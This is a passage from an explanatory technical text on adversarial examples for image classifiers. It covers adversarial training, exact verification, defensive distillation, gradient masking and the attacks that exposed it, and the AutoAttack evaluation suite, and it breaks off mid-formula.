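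Network size matters because a robust classifier must separate the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image, not just the images themselves, which requires a more complicated decision boundary. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a network whose convolutional layers had two and four filters, and kept doubling its size. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks gave every digit the same label, although they could classify digits well after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the wide network's clean accuracy after PGD training was 7.9 points higher than the narrow one's, but its robust accuracy was only 2.1 points higher.

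The MNIST result depends partly on the data. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for every pixel below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a black pixel that an attacker has brightened by 0.3 still gives zero, so the filter removes the perturbation. This works because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and it would not work on colour photographs. Thresholds were not enough by themselves, because when the researchers built similar features into a network by hand and trained it normally, PGD fooled it on every test digit.

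### Why iterated training had failed a year earlier

Mądry and colleagues note that their result contradicts that of Kurakin and colleagues, but do not explain the difference. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that their network was too small. The failure of the smallest MNIST networks fits that explanation, since a network large enough for ordinary classification may be too small for training against PGD.

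Another possible cause is the weight given to adversarial images. In Kurakin and colleagues' recipe for one-step training, these images contributed only about 23% of the total weight. If they used the same recipe with iterated attacks, the network could keep its loss fairly low by classifying clean images well, even if it misclassified the adversarial ones. Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed images.

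Adversarial training can produce some robustness on ImageNet. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested another group's adversarially trained ImageNet network and measured a robust accuracy of 27.6% at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Kurakin and colleagues' one-step network had 7.5% under an iterated attack at the same limit. The later network's clean accuracy was 63.4%, about 15 points lower than theirs. Giving most of the training weight to clean images would discourage such a drop, so the weighting is a plausible cause of the earlier network's lower robustness, but the two projects differed in too many other ways to be sure.

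### Three years of attacks on the released networks

Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their networks in two public contests, *mnist challenge* and *cifar10 challenge* (2017). At first they kept the networks' parameters secret and accepted only transfer attacks. In December 2017 they released the CIFAR-10 network and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. The first entry, 20 steps of PGD, reduced the network's accuracy to 47.0%. The paper reports 45.8% for the same type of attack, so the released network probably differs from the one in the paper.

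| Attack | CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 | MNIST network, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First reported figure | 47.04% | 89.62% |
| 20-step PGD with 10 random starts (August 2018) | 45.21% | – |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack (August 2018) | 44.71% | 88.56% |
| MultiTargeted (2019) | 44.03% | 88.36% |
| AutoAttack (2020) | 44.04% | 88.50% |

More than half of the fall on CIFAR-10 came from repeating PGD from ten starting points. Zheng, in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, optimised the perturbations of many images jointly and gained another half a point. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), Gowal, Uesato and colleagues introduced the MultiTargeted attack, which runs PGD once for each wrong label to raise that label's score relative to the correct one.

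Croce and Hein's AutoAttack gave almost the same figure a year later. The two results are not fully independent, because the most effective of AutoAttack's four attacks on this network also targets the wrong labels one at a time. All this work lowered the measured robust accuracy by only three percentage points, or about 300 of the 10,000 test images. By contrast, for the wide network trained on FGSM examples, changing the test from FGSM to seven steps of PGD lowered measured robust accuracy from 95.1% to zero.

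The MNIST network also lost little accuracy, but some gradient attacks worked poorly on it. In Croce and Hein's test, the best attack on this network was a random search that uses no gradients. It left 88.6% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack, so the gradients were somewhat misleading. They were still useful, because Gowal and colleagues reduced accuracy to 88.21% with ordinary PGD after tuning its optimiser, step size and loss function for this network.

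### Exact minimal perturbations

All these figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, instead computed exact minimal perturbations with a solver called Reluplex. Their network had to be tiny, with three layers of 24 units and about 20,000 weights. It classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly.

Reluplex represents the network as a set of linear equations and ReLU conditions. It either finds an image within a given distance of the original that receives a chosen wrong label or proves that there is none. Carlini and colleagues started with an adversarial example from the Carlini-Wagner attack, then used Reluplex to narrow the range containing the minimum distance to an adversarial example. If the attack's example is at distance 0.04, Reluplex first checks 0.02. If it finds nothing within that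 distance, the minimum lies between 0.02 and 0.04, and the next check is at 0.03. After six checks, the range is narrower than 0.001, the precision they used.

They tried to turn each of ten digits into each of the nine other labels, which gave 90 cases, on an ordinary version of the network and on one trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. The solver often ran out of time, and for ℓ∞ perturbations it finished on both networks in only 35 cases. The table gives the average distances for those cases.

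| Network | Carlini-Wagner attack | True minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Adversarial training | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| Ratio | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Adversarial training increased the true minimum distance by a factor of 4.2. Since the solver checks every possible perturbation, no future attack can change the result for these cases. The attack alone would have given nearly the same factor, because its error was about the same on both networks. The true minimum averaged 12% below the attack's distance on the ordinary network and 11% below it on the adversarially trained one. DeepFool's error, by contrast, had varied enough between networks to distort comparisons.

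The factor of 4.2 is an average over only 35 cases, which are probably unrepresentative because, on the ordinary network, the solver tended to finish when the adversarial example was close to the original image. In seven of the 35, adversarial training made the minimal perturbation smaller, by 13% on average. Over all 90 cases, the smallest distances found by either method averaged 0.061 for the ordinary network and 0.203 for the adversarially trained one, a factor of 3.3, although many of those distances are only upper bounds.

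In many cases, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer to the original image than the one the attack found. According to Carlini and colleagues, the gradient at the original image had led the attack away from the nearest example and towards a more distant one. Adding random steps before the attack hardly helped, whereas a small step in the right direction did. Random restarts can therefore miss a better perturbation, even if 100,000 of them all lead to similar losses.

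### Verification with mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found minimal perturbations 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear conditions in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, where l is negative and u positive. The unit's output y = max(z, 0) is then equivalent to four linear conditions and a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

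y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal z. If a = 0, the first and third force y to be 0. The solver may have to try both values for each such unit, so the number of combinations can double with every unit.

Many units do not need this variable because their input cannot change sign. If z stays positive for every perturbation within the budget, then y = z, and if z stays negative, then y = 0. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds on each unit's input and refine them only when the sign is still uncertain.

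They compared their verifier with PGD on networks from several training methods. One of these, certified training, minimizes a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimizes the loss that an attack finds, which is a lower bound. The true worst-case loss cannot exceed the upper bound, so a weak attack cannot mislead certified training. The table shows robust accuracy on the test images, with a range where the verifier did not finish on every image.

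| Network and training | ReLU units | Budget ε | Under PGD | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial | 400 | 0.1 | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.9% | 92.8% to 95.8% |
| MNIST, certified | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, certified | 4,804 | 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| MNIST, certified | 4,804 | 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| MNIST, certified | 4,804 | 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |
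| CIFAR-10, certified | 107,496 | 8/255 | 23.5% | 22.4% to 22.7% |

For the smaller adversarially trained network, PGD overstated robust accuracy by 0.7 points. This supports Mądry and colleagues' choice of attack, but only at a third of the budget they used on MNIST. PGD's error grew with the budget, reaching three points at 0.3 and almost ten at 0.4 on networks with certified training. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the minimal perturbation was just below the budget.

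### How large a network can be verified

The number of units in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The two MNIST networks with 4,804 units and a budget of 0.1 have the same design, yet the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on the one with certified training and 136 seconds on the adversarially trained one. On average, 121 units could change sign in the first network and 546 in the second. The largest network, with 107,496 units, took 15 seconds per image, and the verifier timed out on only 0.31% of the images.

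Certified training made such a large network verifiable but greatly reduced its accuracy, to only 27% on clean CIFAR-10 images. No comparable proof exists for the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, so its 44% accuracy under attack remains an upper bound on its robust accuracy. In 2020, Croce and Hein still judged that provable defences could not match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for large perturbations.

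By then, certified training had overtaken adversarial training on MNIST. Croce and Hein tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had trained for certification at ε = 0.3. A verifier had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Using tuned PGD at the same budget, Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of at most 88.21%. The certified network is therefore more robust at that budget, and a stronger attack can't change this because no attack can reduce its accuracy below 93.32%.

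Networks without such favourable training are still hard to certify, even when they are small by current standards. On the MNIST network that Maleki and colleagues studied in 2026, two certifiers together left 12% of the images undecided.

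## Defences that failed under stronger attacks, from 2016

The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained lost only a few points of robust accuracy in three years of attacks, but many other defences of the period lost nearly all of theirs, some within months of publication. A common fault was gradient masking. One-step training had produced it by accident, while in these defences it resulted from their design.

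### Defensive distillation

The best-known case began with Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Their method changes the last step of a classifier, the softmax, which turns the raw score z of each label (its logit) into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. If two labels have logits of 5 and 0, the first has a probability of 99.3% at T = 1 and 51.2% at T = 100.

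Papernot and colleagues trained a network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave to every training image. They then trained a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities. A badly written 7 might have the label "60% a 7, 40% a 1" instead of "7". They expected such labels to discourage overconfidence and make the output change less around each image. They set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network on new images.

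They tested the result with a multi-step attack that uses gradients to choose a few pixel values and changes them by a large amount. The attack stopped if it had not succeeded after changing 112 values. The table shows how often it produced a chosen wrong label in 900 attempts per network.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.7% | 67.0% |
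| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.5% | 5.1% |

Defensive distillation changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also resisted FGSM.

They argued theoretically that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature reduces the effect of each pixel on the probabilities. They expected this lower sensitivity to remain after the temperature returned to 1, because the weights stay the same, but said this point needed further analysis.

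### Why the gradients vanished

Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that training at a high temperature changes the logits. Training at T = 100 divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger. The average sum of the logits' absolute values was 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one. Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division but leaves the large logits.

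Suppose the logit for "cat" exceeds the logit for "dog" by 5 in an ordinary network and by 500 in a distilled one. At T = 1, the probability of "dog" is 0.7% in the first network and about 10⁻²¹⁷ in the second. These programs use 32-bit numbers, which cannot hold a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the second probability as zero. The gradient of the loss is proportional to this probability, so it is also zero, and FGSM has no direction in which to step. Multiplying the difference between two logits by 100 does not move the points where it equals zero, so the decision boundary and the adversarial examples stay where they were.

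Papernot and colleagues had found that, at T = 100, the distilled network's average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. They took this as a sign that the distilled network was less sensitive to its input.

The simplest way to repair an attack on defensive distillation is to divide the logits by the temperature T again before computing the gradient. Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that, with this change and two smaller ones, a standard attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images. Dividing the logits also made the L-BFGS attack work again but not FGSM, and they could not explain why.

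### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also designed a new attack that does not depend on the softmax. Let t be the wrong label the attacker wants and Zᵢ the logit for label i. The attack searches for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the highest score among the other labels exceeds the score of label t, or zero if t's score is at least as high. While f is zero, the attack minimises only the size of the perturbation.

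Szegedy and colleagues had minimised a similar sum in 2013, but with the training loss in place of f. Carlini and Wagner found that this loss makes it impossible to choose a good constant c. In their example, the gradient of the loss was about one millionth near the original image and one half near the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large by the end, when the loss should be balanced against the distance from the original image. The difference between two logits changes at a much steadier rate, so a single c works throughout.

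The attack tries 20 values of c for each image, with up to 10,000 gradient steps per value. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, it writes the pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w, which can take any value. Finally, it rounds the pixels to the 256 levels of a real image file and adjusts the image if it no longer fools the network after rounding.

Carlini and Wagner built three versions of their attack, one each for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and the number of pixels changed. All three succeeded on every image, with and without distillation at T = 100. The table shows the average distances when the attacks targeted randomly chosen wrong labels.

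| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |

They concluded that distillation adds almost nothing. That slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances rose by more than three quarters. But an ℓ2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by only about 0.01. The distances are also only upper bounds on the smallest change that would fool the network, so the rise may come from the attack rather than from distillation making the network more robust.

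Papernot and colleagues had reported that distillation raised the share of pixels an attacker must change on MNIST from 1.55% to 14.08%. The 19 pixels in the table are 2.4% of the image. Papernot's attack stopped at 112 pixels, or 14.3%, so the 14.08% figure may mostly reflect attempts that reached the limit.

The effect of temperature is the clearest evidence that the original test measured the weakness of the attack rather than the robustness of the network. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to the adversarial examples was only −0.05.

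Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on other networks. The attack continued until the wrong label led by κ, so a large κ produced examples that the first network misclassified with high confidence. At κ = 20, nearly all of the examples fooled a second ordinary network, but they needed κ = 40 to fool a distilled network every time. Papernot and colleagues could have discovered the problem by running a strong transfer attack, even without knowing its cause.

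### The inventors' reply

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and attributed this to gradient masking. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an "outlier" label for suspicious images. The first network classifies each training image 20 times with random units switched off, and the spread of its logits measures its uncertainty. The second network learns to give the correct label a probability of 1 − 0.9u and the outlier label 0.9u, where u is the image's uncertainty divided by the largest uncertainty in the training set.

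On MNIST, the variant lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 97.3%. It recognised or rejected many of the adversarial digits that two older attacks produced using perturbations with an ℓ2 norm below 4. Transfer attacks did about as well as white-box attacks, so there was less sign of masking. But a Carlini-Wagner-type attack could still evade the defence when κ was between 2 and 2.5, and an attacker free to choose κ would choose a value in that range. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

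### Three causes of masked gradients and their remedies

By 2018, researchers routinely tested defences with multi-step attacks, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that the ICLR conference had accepted that year. It left out defences with proofs of robustness and one that claimed protection only against attackers without access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets that the defences' inventors had chosen.

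One cause of masking is a computational step with no useful derivative. Suppose the two-pixel cat classifier, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4, first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues address this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real classifier to compute the score but replaces such a step with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Rounding barely changes a pixel, so the approximation can be a function that returns its input unchanged. The gradient is then (3, 4), and the attack darkens both pixels by, say, 0.04 at a time.

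| Step | Image | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.76) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.72) | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| 3 | (0.48, 0.68) | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| 4 | (0.44, 0.64) | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.4 |

The approximate gradient lets the attack continue even after changes to the input that don't affect the score. The score itself should still be computed with the defence's real processing step. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for that step to compute the score too, the attack became far weaker against one defence and useless against another.

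One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors meant this to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the encoding alone, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training against an attack of their own. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The combination was therefore worse than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training alone, which gives about 47%. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the network having trained against a weak attack.

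A defence can also mask its gradients with randomness. One of the nine defences resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. A gradient computed for one size and position may be of little use for the next. An attacker can overcome this by computing the gradient for many random choices and averaging the results, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). It works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients.

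Suppose the average gradient for some pixel is 1, but individual measurements follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 10. A single measurement has the correct sign 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The average of 100 measurements has a standard deviation of 1, so it has the correct sign 84% of the time.

The inventors of the resizing defence had attacked it with a small fixed set of sizes and positions, which left 32.8% accuracy. They rejected an attack on all of the roughly 12,500 combinations as computationally impossible, but EOT needs only a fresh sample of them at each step. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

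Very long computations can also make gradients too small or too large to guide an attack. Some defences "purify" an image before classifying it, using an optimisation loop that makes the image more likely under a generative model. The gradient through such a loop is a product of one factor per step. If each factor is 0.5, the product after 100 steps is about 10⁻³⁰, and if each is 2, it is about 10³⁰. Athalye and colleagues propose searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. If a smooth function h turns any input z into such an image, the attacker can replace x with h(z) and adjust z, without computing gradients through the loop.

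This third remedy worked less well in practice than the other two. Against Defense-GAN, a purifier for MNIST digits, it found images that would fool a perfect purifier, but the real purifier was imperfect and altered them. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of the digits, so Defense-GAN is the defence that was only partly broken. BPDA broke PixelDefend, a purifier for CIFAR-10, directly.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy its inventors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
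|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Some of the inventors replied in private correspondence. Those who rebuilt images from patches suggested that their defence might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how it chose the patches. This changes their original claim, which was about attackers with full knowledge. Those who developed a method for detecting adversarial examples said they had never meant it as a defence.

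### What held up, and an error in the attack

The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47% for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and could not contradict any of the claims made in the original paper. The other defence, cascade adversarial training, adds multi-step adversarial examples from an earlier network to one-step training. Its robust accuracy was about 16% at a budget of 0.015, compared with over 70% for Mądry and colleagues' method at the same budget. The 16% figure held up because the developers of cascade adversarial training had already tested their network with a strong attack.

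Nine papers from one conference are a small sample. Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection against perturbations in other norms. Adding PixelDefend did not improve robustness over adversarial training alone.

One of the seven verdicts was based on a mistake. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random units each time the network runs, and its inventors had tested it only against a single-step gradient attack. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reported that an attack using averaged gradients reduced its accuracy to 0%. More than two years later, Carlini (2020) disclosed in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that he had re-implemented the defence incorrectly. The 2018 attack does not work on the correct version, but a slightly changed attack that adds BPDA reduces accuracy to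 0.1%, so the verdict was still right.

Carlini writes that he should have noticed the error when his re-implementation needed a different setting from the one in the original paper. He found the discrepancy only because both groups had released their code. Re-implementing the defences in the 2018 study also took five times longer than attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues.

### Attacks that use no gradients

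BPDA requires an attacker to know which step of the defence blocks the gradient. Gradient-free attacks avoid the question by estimating the gradient from the network's outputs. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It draws a random direction v in which every pixel's entry is +1 or −1, measures the function at a distance δ either way along v, and computes

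g = v·(f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)) / 2δ

The attack averages g over many random directions, takes a step and moves the result back inside the budget. For the two-pixel classifier without rounding, v = (1, 1) gives g = (7, 7) and v = (1, −1) gives g = (−1, 1). Their average is (3, 4), the exact gradient.

SPSA can also get past a misleading gradient if δ is large enough. The one-pixel classifier that defeats FGSM has a gradient of −10 at the original image. With δ = 0.05, SPSA compares a score of 2 on one side with 0 on the other and estimates the slope as 20, which is the true slope a short distance away.

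SPSA's drawback is that it takes a lot of computation. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports testing an adversarially trained network with SPSA, using 40 steps per image and a batch of 8,192 at each step. The network's accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, and SPSA rarely did better than PGD on any single image. This is good evidence against gradient masking in this network, since an attack that ignores gradients should do much better than PGD if the gradients are misleading.

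Uesato and colleagues call the average worst-case loss the adversarial risk. An attack gives only a lower bound on this risk, so a researcher who designs a defence to reduce the measured risk is optimising a surrogate, and may end up with a network that resists that attack but still has a high adversarial risk.

Choosing between designs can go wrong in the same way as one-step training. Papernot and colleagues tried a range of temperatures and found that T = 100 gave the lowest attack success. Carlini and Wagner measured no gain in robustness from this choice, which had only selected the network on which the attack worked worst.

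### Warning signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five observations that suggest an attack is failing for reasons other than robustness. An evaluator can check all of them without knowing how the defence works.

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack. The multi-step attack has the same information and more chances to use it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
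- A transfer attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, the inventors' own results showed 67% accuracy under a transfer attack and 80% under their white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. It could replace a cat with a photograph of a dog, so it should always succeed.
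- Accuracy does not fall as ε grows, as in the one-step network of Kurakin and colleagues. A larger budget should only help the attacker.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example, a working gradient attack should have found one as well.

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that these signs may miss some cases of masking. Most of the signs compare attacks, so they can all be absent if every attack in the test has the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues published a longer checklist in 2019 and described it as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. They warned that following it without thinking about the particular defence would probably do more harm than good.

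### Adaptive attacks

The broader remedy is an adaptive attack, which someone designs for a particular defence after its inventors have fixed every detail. Athalye and colleagues compare it to the final test on unseen data in ordinary machine learning. If the inventors change the defence in response, they need a new attack that takes the change into account. The attacker may use anything the threat model allows. Athalye and colleagues see no sense in limiting computing time, because a network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

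By 2020, most researchers accepted this standard and reported adaptive attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen defences from three leading conferences, even though the inventors had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. The thirteen illustrate a range of strategies and are not a random sample, so we can't infer from them what share of published defences would fail. They do show that an inventor's adaptive attack can be too weak to reveal a defence's flaws.

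Some of the techniques worked on several defences, but none would have broken all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since each needs careful adjustment to its target. If so, testing a defence against a standard set of attacks is not enough to show that it is robust.

### A randomised defence from 2026

The same questions arise for new defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 76.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network that never trained on adversarial examples. Its units are oscillators that start in random states and move closer to their neighbours' states over several steps. The researchers first trained the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trained it to classify. Without the first stage, the oscillator network reached 65.0%.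 Using the first stage with an ordinary network gave almost no robustness.

They compare this with 71.3% for DiffPure, a purification method that uses a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise from an image step by step. Both figures come from a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, which averages each gradient over 20 random draws. Averaging deals with the randomness but does not by itself fix gradients that become useless over a long series of steps, which PixelDefend's inventors had thought would protect their purifier from attack. Neither figure is therefore conclusive evidence of how robust these two methods are.

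Habibi and colleagues anticipated the objection and also ran a black-box attack that needs no gradients, a transfer attack, and PGD with up to 100 steps. They also built versions of the network with fixed starting states, which an attacker can target without averaging. These are sensible checks for masking, although the transfer attack used only one source network with a quite different design. Carlini and Wagner had to raise κ to 40 before their examples transferred reliably to a distilled network, so a failed transfer attack at ordinary strength is weak evidence.

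Increasing the dimension of each oscillator from two to four raised clean accuracy but sharply reduced robust accuracy. Habibi and colleagues take this to mean that robustness depends on keeping the dynamics within narrow limits. The result would also fit a network whose gradients mislead attacks when the oscillators have two dimensions but not when they have four. An attacker could test this by computing adversarial examples on the four-dimensional version, whose gradients appear to be useful, and applying them to the two-dimensional one.

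## Standard attack suites and what they still miss, from 2020

Researchers have to design a new adaptive attack for each defence, which makes adaptive attacks impractical as a routine test. In 2020, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks designed for anyone to run without tuning. They tried it on more than 50 models, and for nearly all of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. AutoAttack has since become the standard test for image classifiers, and researchers have begun to measure what it misses.

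### How PGD fails when the gradients are useful

Before AutoAttack, most papers tested their defences only with PGD or weaker versions of it. PGD's fixed step size can make it miss an adversarial example even if every gradient points the right way.

Suppose an attacker may change a single pixel by up to 0.1. The loss rises until the change reaches 0.05 and then falls, and the network gives a wrong label only between 0.045 and 0.055. With steps of 0.04, PGD goes from 0 to 0.04, overshoots to 0.08, and then keeps alternating between those two values. With steps of 0.001, it would eventually succeed, but after 40 steps it has only reached 0.04.

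Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Except with very small steps, the loss levelled off early, and no step size reached the loss that their own attack achieved. Neither many steps nor a flat loss curve therefore guarantees a strong attack. Durgule, for example, judged 20 steps enough because the loss had stopped rising by then.

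PGD can also fail because of the loss it maximises. This is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability p_y. Its gradient with respect to the image, with zᵢ for the logit of label i, is

(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong labels i

When p_y is close to 1, every coefficient in this formula is close to zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying all the logits by 100 has this effect without changing any predicted label, which is how defensive distillation defeated FGSM.

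Croce and Hein found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. A cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy only slightly, from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%. Simply dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, and an attack with a different loss reduced accuracy to 41.2%.

### A high loss without a wrong label

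Another weakness of cross-entropy is that it gives only an upper bound on the error rate, even if an attack finds its exact maximum. When the network misclassifies an image, the probability p_y it assigns to the correct label is at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2. The cross-entropy divided by log 2 is therefore at least 1 for every misclassified image, and it is never negative, so its average is at least the error rate.

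Cross-entropy is an upper bound on classification error, so minimising it during training limits the number of errors. An attack that maximises it may not cause more errors, because the bound can rise while the error rate stays the same. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) argues that adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero-sum game, in which the trainer minimises the upper bound and the attacker maximises the classification error itself.

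Three classes are enough to show the difference. Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations of a cat photograph, which lead to these probabilities:

| Perturbation | Cat | Dog | Bird | Cross-entropy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.08 | cat |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.80 | dog |

Suppose an image has two allowed perturbations, A and B, where A has the higher cross-entropy loss but only B is misclassified. An attack that maximises cross-entropy returns A, and the evaluator counts the image as robust although B is an adversarial example. With two classes this cannot happen, because log 2 is the highest loss a correctly classified image can have and the lowest a misclassified one can have. With ten classes, the model can still predict the correct label at a loss of almost log 10, or 2.30, and with 1,000 classes at a loss of almost 6.91.

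An attacker can avoid the problem by maximising the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2016. This difference is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. Croce and Hein compared the two losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The best of their PGD versions left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the logit difference. An automatically adjusted step size lowered each figure by only about one point, so the choice of loss mattered more. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from avoiding vanishing gradients and how much from aiming directly at an error.

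### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with steps of 2ε and uses momentum. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far. In the one-pixel example, halving the step from 0.04 to 0.02 and then to 0.01 takes the search from 0.04 to 0.05, where it succeeds.

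One version of APGD maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

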